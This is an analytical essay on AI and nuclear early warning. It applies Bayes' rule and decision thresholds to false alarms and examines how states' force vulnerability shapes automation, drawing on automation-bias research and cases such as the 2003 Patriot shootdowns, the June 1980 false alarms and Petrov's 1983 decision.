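It is tempting to conclude that an alarm from this system is 99% or even 99.9% likely to be right. Both figures answer a different question, namely how often the system is right when we already know whether there is an attack. A leader knows only that the alarm has sounded. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that the leader needs:

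p = (d × b) / (d × b + e × (1 − b))

Here b is the probability of an attack before the alarm (the prior), d is the detection rate, e is the false-alarm rate, and p is the probability of an attack after the alarm.

In ten million ordinary days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. On the other 9,999,900 days, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 1%. That is almost a thousand times the chance before the alarm, so the alarm is well worth investigating, but it is still almost certainly false.

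In a severe crisis, an attack is more likely. Suppose the chance of one on a given day, before any alarm, rises to 1%, and the system performs as before. Out of 10,000 such days, an attack would occur on 100, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise roughly ten false alarms on the other 9,900 days. When the alarm sounded, the chance of an attack would be about 91%.

But the system probably wouldn't perform as before, because in a crisis the rival may disperse its missiles, send more submarines to sea and switch its radars to different modes, all of which the system has rarely seen. If this raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the same 9,900 days would bring 495 false alarms, and an alarm would mean only about a 17% chance of an attack.

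A leader who relied on the peacetime error rate would therefore put the chance of an attack at 91% when the right figure was 17%. This is overreliance in the strict sense, but it doesn't require blind faith in machines. The leader could apply Bayes' rule correctly to an error rate that engineers had measured honestly and still get a badly wrong answer, because the rate was measured under different conditions. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that good performance in peacetime can give leaders a false sense of security about a system that has never faced the task they bought it for.

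A similar mistake is possible when the system raises no alarm. If the prior is 1% and the system catches 99% of real attacks, the absence of an alarm reduces the chance of an attack to about 0.01%. If the system catches only half of real attacks, because the simulations left out the attacker's methods, the chance falls only to about 0.5%.

The obvious remedy is a second sensor. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that the United States requires two different sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before it launches a retaliatory strike. The country mainly uses infrared satellites and radars. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology, because the two sensors detect different physical phenomena. The table shows how much a second alarm would add to the estimated chance of an attack in the invented example,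 if both sensors had the same error rates and independent errors.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance after one alarm | Chance after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 80% |

The last column depends heavily on the two alarms being independent. If the same exercise, software fault or cyberattack can trigger both, the second alarm may add almost no evidence of an attack. Such common causes are also more likely in a crisis.

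### Where the prior comes from

No sensor measures the prior, so in practice it comes from strategic warning. Barrett and colleagues describe how the American warning system combined strategic warning with sensor data during the Cold War, drawing on the nuclear specialist Bruce Blair's account of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning command. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. When tensions were high, strategic intelligence already counted as positive, so a positive indication from either the satellites or the radars was enough.

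Bayes' rule supports demanding less proof when an attack is more likely. But NORAD's formula treated a tense political situation as if it were a second sensor. In the invented example, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a crisis plus one alarm gives a 17% chance of an attack, while alarms from two independent sensors give 80%.

Because NORAD also worried about saboteurs, it was prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. This would have made false alarms more common just as NORAD was lowering its standard of proof. American officers responded to possible attack signals at three levels. From 1977 to 1983, they held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, the lowest level. Either none or two a year reached the next level, a threat assessment conference. As far as is known, no American alarm has ever reached the third, at which the president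 would decide whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues' model assumes that in a crisis, any display conference that officers cannot resolve is equivalent to a threat assessment conference, so many more ordinary glitches could become serious.

Only one side may think there is a crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, describes Able Archer as a possible one-sided crisis. A state that thinks it is peacetime has no reason to avoid activity that would alarm a rival that already thinks an attack is much more likely.

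Analysts could make the prior more explicit. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a model to help an analyst decide when to warn a leader. In each period, the analyst updates the probability of every possible state of the crisis, projects how the crisis may develop, and weighs warning now against waiting for better information. The model also revises the credibility of each source as new reports come in and treats sources that depend on each other as one, as the KGB should have done with its London reports.

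Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It tracked the probable position of the Japanese aircraft carriers on a grid of the Pacific. The possible targets included Manila Bay, Singapore and Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is. American listeners picked up no signals from the carriers after 26 November. Some analysts reported "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which sounded like evidence that the carriers had stayed at home.

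The carriers' radio silence was evidence of where they might be, because it was more likely in some situations than in others. A March 1941 study by two American commanders had warned that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without advance notice from intelligence, but analysts expected a lot of radio traffic near Japan's Pacific island territories. The longer the silence lasted, the less likely it was that the carriers were near those islands, and the more seriously analysts should have taken the possibility of an attack on Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell found that the probabilities of the different attacks were still fairly low, but that the estimates may have been valuable to commanders because the stakes were so high.

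This is a good argument for careful reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that software could estimate the chance of a nuclear attack. The section of the model on Japanese intentions needed 103 judgements. The fleet's movements would have needed about 776 more, which Blum and Paté-Cornell replaced with a simple rule that ships usually move towards their target. They also built the model knowing where the carriers had gone. And they assumed that the crisis would eventually end in an attack, so "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That assumption is convenient for December 1941 but dangerous for nuclear crises, all of which have so far ended without an attack.

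The abstract of *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them is so limited, and asks how much this should matter when the stakes include accidental nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty estimating how likely leaders would be to launch after a mistaken but serious warning. For calm periods they had one relevant case, from 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket caused a warning that reached Russian leaders, who did not launch. For crises, the most dangerous situation, they found no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This honestly reflects the lack of evidence, but it means the model's answer for crises is not based on any observations.

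### How sure a leader should be

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate would not tell a leader what to do. That also depends on the cost of each possible mistake.

Let p be the probability that an attack is real, once the leader has taken all the evidence into account. Let F be the added loss from acting on a false alarm, compared with waiting. Let M be the added loss from ignoring a real attack, compared with acting. The expected added loss from acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected added loss from waiting is p × M. Acting is the better choice only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

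p > F / (F + M)

If the action is to launch nuclear missiles on warning, F is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. M covers only what the state loses by waiting, such as missiles destroyed in their silos, some of its ability to retaliate or, in the worst case, all of it. It is easy to overestimate M by counting all the destruction from the incoming warheads, most of which would arrive whatever the leader did.

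Suppose F is 100. A state with submarines safely at sea loses little by waiting, so M might be 5, and its leader should launch only if the probability of an attack is above 95%. For a state that expects a first strike to destroy most of its weapons, M might be 100, and the threshold falls to 50%.

These thresholds make the earlier error much more serious for states with vulnerable forces. In the crisis example, a leader who trusts the peacetime false-alarm rate believes an attack is 91% likely, when the correct figure is 17%. A leader with secure forces waits at either probability, but one with vulnerable forces launches at 91%, and in five out of six such cases there was no attack.

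Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, derived essentially the same threshold for a pre-emptive strike. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) compares a state's payoffs if neither side attacks, if it strikes first and if its rival strikes first. The "critical risk" is the probability of a rival's attack at which striking and waiting are equally good. It equals the loss from striking instead of staying at peace (F), divided by the loss from suffering a first strike instead of staying at peace (F + M).

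Ellsberg's version also shows that a state's threshold depends on its rival's forces. If American weapons were very vulnerable, a Soviet first strike would be more attractive, and the Soviet critical risk would fall. An attack could then seem a rational response even to the ambiguous signals that every warning system sometimes produces. Ellsberg used the example of unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. These missiles would do much more damage in a first strike than in a second, so they would lower the critical risk on both sides. Missile submarines and hardened silos would raise it. If striking first were no better than being struck first, M would be zero, and a state would prefer to wait even if it were certain that an attack was coming.

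Most decisions made in response to a warning have much lower stakes than a launch. Waking the president does very little harm if the alarm is false. If F is 1 and M is 100, the threshold is about 1%, which is roughly the probability of an attack after a single peacetime alarm in the invented example. That alarm could therefore justify a phone call but not come close to justifying a launch. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model gives each type of alert its own penalty and the minimum notice needed for the response. People could apply a different threshold to each decision if a system reported a probability instead of only "attack" or "no attack".

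Leaders can also wait and check again if they have time. For an attack with land-based missiles, Barrett and colleagues' most likely values give American leaders about 15 minutes to decide under a policy of launch under attack and about 20 under launch on warning. The Russian figures are about 11 and 16 minutes. For missiles fired from nearby submarines, the estimates are effectively zero for Russian leaders and at most about three minutes for American leaders. More time lets a state collect better evidence before deciding whether p exceeds the threshold, which is the best argument for using AI in early warning. Messmer thinks faster and more thorough analysis could reduce the danger by giving leaders longer to decide.

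The formula does not specify what F and M should include. A leader who counts deaths in other countries as well as at home will have a larger F and therefore a higher threshold. A leader who sees no value in retaliating once deterrence has failed may set M close to zero. Ellsberg called this kind of framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and said it could not provide answers.

### Secure forces and the appetite for automation

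Horowitz and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict which states would take the greatest risks with automation. A state that is confident of its second-strike capability expects to be able to retaliate even if it misses the first signs of an attack, so it has less need for a fast system that might be wrong. A state that fears losing its weapons may accept more false alarms to get a quicker warning. In the fullest version of this argument, published in 2026, Horowitz held that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capabilities, independently of AI, the less likely they are to integrate AI in ways that make rapid escalation more likely.

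SIPRI describes a similar pressure from a rival's technology. A state that fears it is falling behind, and that this could weaken its ability to retaliate, may put more automation and AI into its own nuclear forces, even if the rival's technology doesn't work very well.

The threshold formula supports part of this hypothesis. It explains why a vulnerable state might launch on weaker evidence, but not why it should accept a less accurate system. A mistaken launch would be just as disastrous for a vulnerable state as for a secure one, and a state with a 50% threshold has more to fear from an overestimate of the chance of attack. In principle, it should therefore value accuracy more. The hypothesis also has to assume that gaining speed means losing accuracy and that frightened governments will choose speed.

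A vulnerable state can also reduce M directly by hiding its missiles, hardening its silos or sending more submarines to sea. Automation can do the same. Former Soviet officers described Perimeter, the "dead hand" system, as a way to relieve their leaders of the pressure to use their weapons or lose them after an ambiguous warning. The leaders could wait if retaliation was certain even after they were dead. Perimeter fits the prediction that an insecure state will turn to risky automation, but it was meant to make a launch on a false alarm less likely.

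The United States does not fit a simple version of the hypothesis well. It has a large fleet of missile submarines, yet Saalman found that it also has by far the most official material on AI in nuclear forces, with China second. This may only be because the American government publishes more. Most of the uses Saalman lists, such as maintenance and diagnostics, would not count as dangerous, and Horowitz observes that senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system.

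Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike make it safer for a state to wait, but they don't guarantee that its procedures will make use of that safety. The United States has kept missile submarines at sea since the early 1960s, yet NORAD still planned to accept a warning from a single sensor, or even an outage, as a sign of attack in a crisis. Almost all the missiles on high alert today also belong to the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals.

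### China's concern about missed attacks

China is the best test case for the hypothesis because its nuclear force has long been small and its leaders have worried openly about losing it. Horowitz and colleagues reported that American officials were more concerned about false alarms, whereas Chinese officials gave priority to avoiding missed attacks, which corresponds to a high M in the formula.

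The main evidence comes from *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018), a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings, many of them from military institutes. Richter and Tom summarise it as finding that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with solving the problem of missed attacks. But the review also found that most of the technical research was fairly conservative and dealt with improving existing military equipment. The writings show what Chinese engineers were working on, which is only indirect evidence of how leaders would weigh an alarm.

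Chinese scholars have also made the theoretical argument. According to Saalman's 2026 survey, the same 2018 Tsinghua University report that expressed hope that AI would give leaders more credible information also argued that AI can be destabilising if it makes retaliation less credible, even without destroying a country's ability to retaliate. The report listed the tracking of mobile missile launchers as a Chinese and Russian fear, and warned that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. Leaders would have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

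More recent evidence suggests that China is emphasizing speed. The US Department of Defense assesses that China now has large radars and infrared satellites that would let it launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads detonate. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and missiles on high alert as necessary and contains very little about false alarms. In 2025 China's National Defense University publicly praised an official at a missile research academy for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

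Richter and Tom are particularly concerned about sensor fusion. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have designed systems that combine data from several sensors into one judgement about whether an object is a ballistic missile. This can reduce the effect of noise and keep the system working if one sensor fails. But operators who see only a single high-confidence result may no longer be able to tell whether two physically different sensors detected the missile separately or one strong but faulty signal dominated the result. They could then lose the independent confirmation that dual phenomenology is supposed to provide. Fusion is compatible with a two-source rule as long as operators can still see each sensor's separate assessment.

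Chinese experts also appear to take false alarms seriously. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Another team proposed combining several radar scans before declaring a detection. In 2021 an expert writing in the military's official newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Some analysts cited in China Brief hope AI will help separate real warnings from false ones and give leaders more time.

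Richter and Tom think China's military prefers technical fixes to political or procedural safeguards that would slow it down. That is a plausible reading of the published work, but technical journals can be expected to publish technical fixes, and China would have good reason to keep its launch procedures secret. Richter and Tom also say that nobody can judge with high confidence whether China requires two independent sources.

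China's past behaviour also does not easily fit a simple version of the hypothesis. For decades its force was much more vulnerable than the American one, so according to the formula China should have been eager to launch on warning. Instead it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it apparently still keeps most of its warheads away from their missiles. Either its leaders thought a few surviving weapons would deter an attack, which would make M smaller than it looks, or they lacked the technology for a faster response. If the second explanation is right, the new radars and satellites could change Chinese behaviour considerably.

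### Russia, other insecure states and regime type

Horowitz's evidence on Russia is mostly about weapons. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Horowitz suggests that its conventional weakness relative to the United States could explain this interest. Russian leaders also fear that American missile defences and precision weapons could together neutralise their deterrent. But a state can build an uncrewed torpedo without relying on software to estimate whether an attack is coming, so we can infer little about decision support from this evidence.

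The limited public information about Russian warning procedures is mixed. In a crisis, Russian forces could transmit a missile attack signal based on radar data alone, without the satellite confirmation they would normally want. According to Barrett and colleagues' source, they might then use stricter criteria for identifying targets and track them for longer. That would be a sensible way to compensate for the missing satellite data, and it is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for an insecure state.

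Horowitz also expects highly vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. This follows from the theory, but there is no public evidence that either country has adopted AI for nuclear warning. The reasoning also risks being circular. Outsiders can't measure a government's confidence in its second-strike capability, so analysts may infer insecurity from the same risky systems it is supposed to explain.

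The type of government may also matter. Autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or turn their weapons on the regime. Horowitz argues that such leaders may like algorithms because they reduce the number of people between the ruler and the weapons. But leaders who want to keep power for themselves may also be reluctant to delegate any of it to a machine. Horowitz's argument applies more naturally to carrying out a launch order than to estimating the chance of an attack, since an autocrat who fears disobedience does not necessarily need a faster warning.

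Regime type is also hard to separate from vulnerability. Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies and have reasons to doubt that their forces would survive or get through. The democracies that Horowitz contrasts with autocracies include the United States and Britain, which both have missile submarines. There are only nine nuclear-armed states, and almost no public record of how any of them would use AI in a crisis, so no statistical comparison could show which factor matters more. Horowitz concedes that the evidence so far barely supports even a weak claim about how better algorithms will affect nuclear stability.

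## How users come to trust a system too much

Someone has to read the output of a state's warning system and decide how far to believe it, whether the state's nuclear forces are secure or vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues feared that in a crisis this person might give up their own judgement and follow the machine. This would be an extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking it against other information. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators, air defence accidents and a few false nuclear alarms.

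### How much weight an output deserves

A user overrelies on a system by giving its output too much weight, whatever happens afterwards. Another form of Bayes' rule shows how much weight an alarm deserves:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (d / e)

In the invented crisis example, an alarm should have multiplied the odds of an attack by about 20, but a leader who used the peacetime false-alarm rate would have multiplied them by 990. That is overreliance even if the attack turns out to be real. A leader who multiplies the odds by 20 and acts sensibly on the result has given the alarm the right weight, even if bad luck makes the decision a terrible mistake.

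Trusting a system too little is also a mistake. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. A warning officer with the same aversion might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

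Researchers cannot observe how much weight a user gives a system's output, so they usually infer it from what the user does when the system is wrong. But the same behaviour can have several causes. An officer who misses an attack that the system failed to flag may have trusted the system too much, been busy with something else or never learned to read the raw data. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can hide these differences, and that the usual response of more training or new procedures does not address every cause.

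### Missed events and false prompts

Users make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and an error of commission when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

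Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was not. Over eight trials with 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

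Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that when the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it 65% of the time. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. Checking every instruction would have taken attention away from the joystick, and a missed gauge did no real harm, so skipping some checks may have been sensible. The same habit would be much more dangerous in nuclear warning, where a single error could outweigh thousands of correct reports.

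The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But the gauges were always right, so students should have ignored any instruction that contradicted them, and a student who didn't look at the gauges could not know when this happened. People can therefore rely too much on a machine they consider mediocre if checking it is a nuisance. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In Skitka's table, the more often students thought the aid gave bad instructions, the fewer errors they made, but this relationship is reversed in the accompanying text.

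Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit computer gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the computer's message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots were likely to falsely remember seeing the confirming signs they expected. An officer with a similar false memory might sincerely tell a commander that a second sensor had confirmed an attack.

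Experience does not reliably protect users from relying too much on a system. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow the aid. In Mosier's research on pilots, the more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

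### Why people stop checking

People have little reason to keep checking a system that has performed well for a long time. Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the US Army's Patriot air defence system, writes in *Patriot Wars* that long periods of successful operation make crews complacent, so they omit checks they would otherwise make. Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Nuclear warning officers can go their whole careers without facing that minute of panic, and a more reliable system gives them even fewer chances to practise doubting it.

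People also tend to make less effort when they share a task. In one experiment Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. Skitka suspects that users treat a computer as another team member and make less effort in the same way. Nuclear warning involves many people as well as computers, and each person may assume that someone else has looked at the raw data.

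Making people feel accountable might reduce overreliance, but it is hard to do. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to hold pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps careful pilots already feel more accountable.

Fear of blame can lead users to follow a system's advice. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an officer who overrides a system and is wrong will take the blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. This is plausible, but officers can also be blamed for following a system. After a Patriot battery shot down an American jet in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement.

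Time pressure makes overreliance more likely because people in a hurry tend to accept the first plausible answer. Some supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone must still verify the output, which could use up the time saved. If the software identifies a launch three minutes earlier but experts need four minutes to check its reasoning, the leader has a minute less than before. But officers already have to check warnings today, so the net effect depends on how much longer AI output takes to check, if at all. Checking probably takes longer if an opaque model produces only a verdict, but it may not if the software directs an officer to the relevant radar track.

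Commanders can also create time pressure where the situation does not require it. Amoroso and colleagues cite investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call into AI systems that the Israeli military used to identify bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources in the investigations said superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. One source said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked, only to confirm the target was male. No incoming missile required this speed. A human approved each recommendation, but the approval had become close to a formality.

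Automation can also erode the skills that people need to catch its mistakes. According to Hawley, operators who rarely do a task by hand are slower to notice problems and to regain control. They also need to know more about the system than before, because they have to recognise the unusual cases it gets wrong. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army instead gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

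### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot works in much more crowded skies. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper about the Army's growing trust in automatic operation, but he did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

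During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Its descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery sent an identification request but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

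The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes a Patriot battery's shootdown of the aircraft partly to doctrine and training. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the inquiry found seven other groups of contributory factors. Programmers had based the recognition criteria on missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about the other aircraft nearby. A working transponder on the Tornado would have prevented the shootdown even if the crew had trusted the software just as much.

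After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire until an officer had taken a second look. On 2 April (the date FlightGlobal gives), electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot unit to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired at once. Its missile searched for the non-existent target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The accident required both this mistake and the false track, so it is a less clear case of overreliance than the Tornado's loss.

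The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. A largely automatic system might have suited a heavy missile attack, but here almost everything Patriot's radars could see was friendly. By Bayes' rule, the crews should have demanded much stronger evidence before treating a track as hostile. The Army had taught them the opposite, so it would be unfair to blame the error only on their psychology.

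Unlike a strategic decision support system, Patriot is a weapon whose software could fire without waiting for a person. National leaders would also have more advisers than a battery crew has. But in the Tornado case, people made the decision. They were trained, followed the rules of engagement, and had about as little time as some leaders might have after a missile launch from a nearby submarine.

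### The faulty display of June 1980

Officers can also act on a warning they do not believe. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs two such incidents from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The command could also see data directly from the satellites and radars that would have detected such missiles, and these showed no attack. Two minutes after the first warning, the command's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

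NORAD reported within minutes that no sensor had detected anything. Even so, the duty officer at the Pentagon later escalated the discussion to a threat assessment conference, which led an airborne command post to take off in the Pacific. According to a Senate report, every command post was by then convinced that the data were wrong. The incident lasted 33 minutes.

Three days later, the false missiles appeared again while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Strategic Air Command again told its crews to start their engines, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command centres had ended their conference. Investigators traced the fault to a 47-cent chip that randomly inserted the digit 2 into messages about the number of incoming missiles.

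Starting the engines on 3 June was reasonable if officers thought an attack even slightly possible, because it was easy to reverse and would have saved bombers in a real attack. Starting them again on 6 June is harder to defend, because they already knew the display was unreliable. But they may not have trusted the display on either day. They were following checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and the checklists apparently had no step for deciding that the equipment was broken. This is the sort of case Alberdi has in mind, because officers who trusted the display less might have done the same.

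The officers could telephone NORAD and check the number on the screen against the sensor data. If the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead, the call would have helped much less unless someone at NORAD knew how the software had reached it.

### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. He recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that a siren sounded and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". A minute later the siren went off again. The computer reported a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and its message changed to "missile strike".

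The satellite had measured sunlight. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds. The system had begun operating only the previous year, and this may have been the first time they had aligned this way.

Petrov looked for other evidence. The British research institute Chatham House reports that readings from other satellites matched the first, but that he had no radar confirmation and poor weather ruled out a visual check. The reliability rating made him suspicious because he thought the system could not technically give its highest rating in those conditions. He had also heard many times that an American attack would be massive, and starting a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base made no sense. He reported a false alarm.

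Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. If he remembered correctly, he was far from sure the computer was wrong. He may have decided as he did because he thought wrongly reporting an attack would be worse than missing one. He gave the alarm some weight, but much less than the word "highest" suggested.

Petrov also knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs, and says the system had entered service before it was fully ready. He had been debugging its main computer for several weeks. He was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill, and another officer might have had less reason to doubt the screen.

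Accounts differ on how close the world came to war, and it is unclear how much depended on Petrov's report. According to the BBC, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if he had reported an attack. But Chatham House notes that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch under attack, not on warning, and that several levels of command stood between Petrov and the Soviet leader. The General Staff may also have received the satellite alarm automatically.

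His reasoning would not have exposed every false alarm. The faulty American display had shown 200 missiles and later more than 2,000, which is what he expected a real attack to look like. Developers who train a modern system on simulated massive attacks could easily build one whose mistakes also look like massive attacks.

Petrov was right to override the system, but doing so did not help his career, which gave other officers little reason to follow his example. His superiors first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook, according to press reports cited by the National Security Archive. Petrov thought that rewarding him would have required someone to punish the system's designers.

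### Experiments with AI advice

An undergraduate researcher tested how ordinary people would behave in a position like Petrov's. The 113 participants worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, with a minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decided whether to strike first. The researcher also gave two of the three groups a manipulated risk assessment, which they believed came from an AI system trained on military data.

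After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw the AI give sensible assessments every time, and another saw it make one obvious mistake. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. In the group that had seen only good advice, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen its mistake.

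The difference is large but depends on few people. The percentages correspond to 11 of 35 participants, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested how they responded to bad advice. No group had a human adviser, who might have persuaded just as many people to launch. Real officers would have far more at stake than the participants, which might make them more careful, but they could also have years of good experience with a system instead of four successful predictions.

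It is also unclear whether the group that had seen the AI fail ended up with the right amount of trust. The AI's assessments had been sensible in three of four cases, yet on average its last assessment did not significantly change people's estimates. Ignoring it was correct here, but people who dismiss an aid entirely after one mistake would also dismiss its good advice. The experiment never tested this group with a correct warning that was hard to verify from the indicators, so the result could reflect either healthy scepticism or algorithm aversion.

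Horowitz and the political scientist Lauren Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects trust in it. They gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* compares this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

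This finding matters for political leaders, many of whom probably know a little about AI without being experts. But the participants were members of the public, and a wrong identification in the survey had no consequences. The experimenters also could not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in education or caution, so a training course might not make a general or a president behave like them.

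### Horowitz's three periods

Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three periods. In the first, automation bias, people think the technology is better than it is. Horowitz considers this period the most dangerous for strategic stability because states may give early-warning tasks to software that is not ready for them. In the second, the trust gap, disappointment and accidents lower people's expectations while the technology continues to improve, so users reject tools that would help them. In the third, calibration, experience brings users' confidence into line with the technology's real performance.

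Too little trust can also do harm. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, and this probably hurt the army's performance. In nuclear warning, officers might ignore software that could have shown an alarm was false. But Horowitz also thinks that slightly too much doubt could help guard against automation bias when the task is to detect a missile attack.

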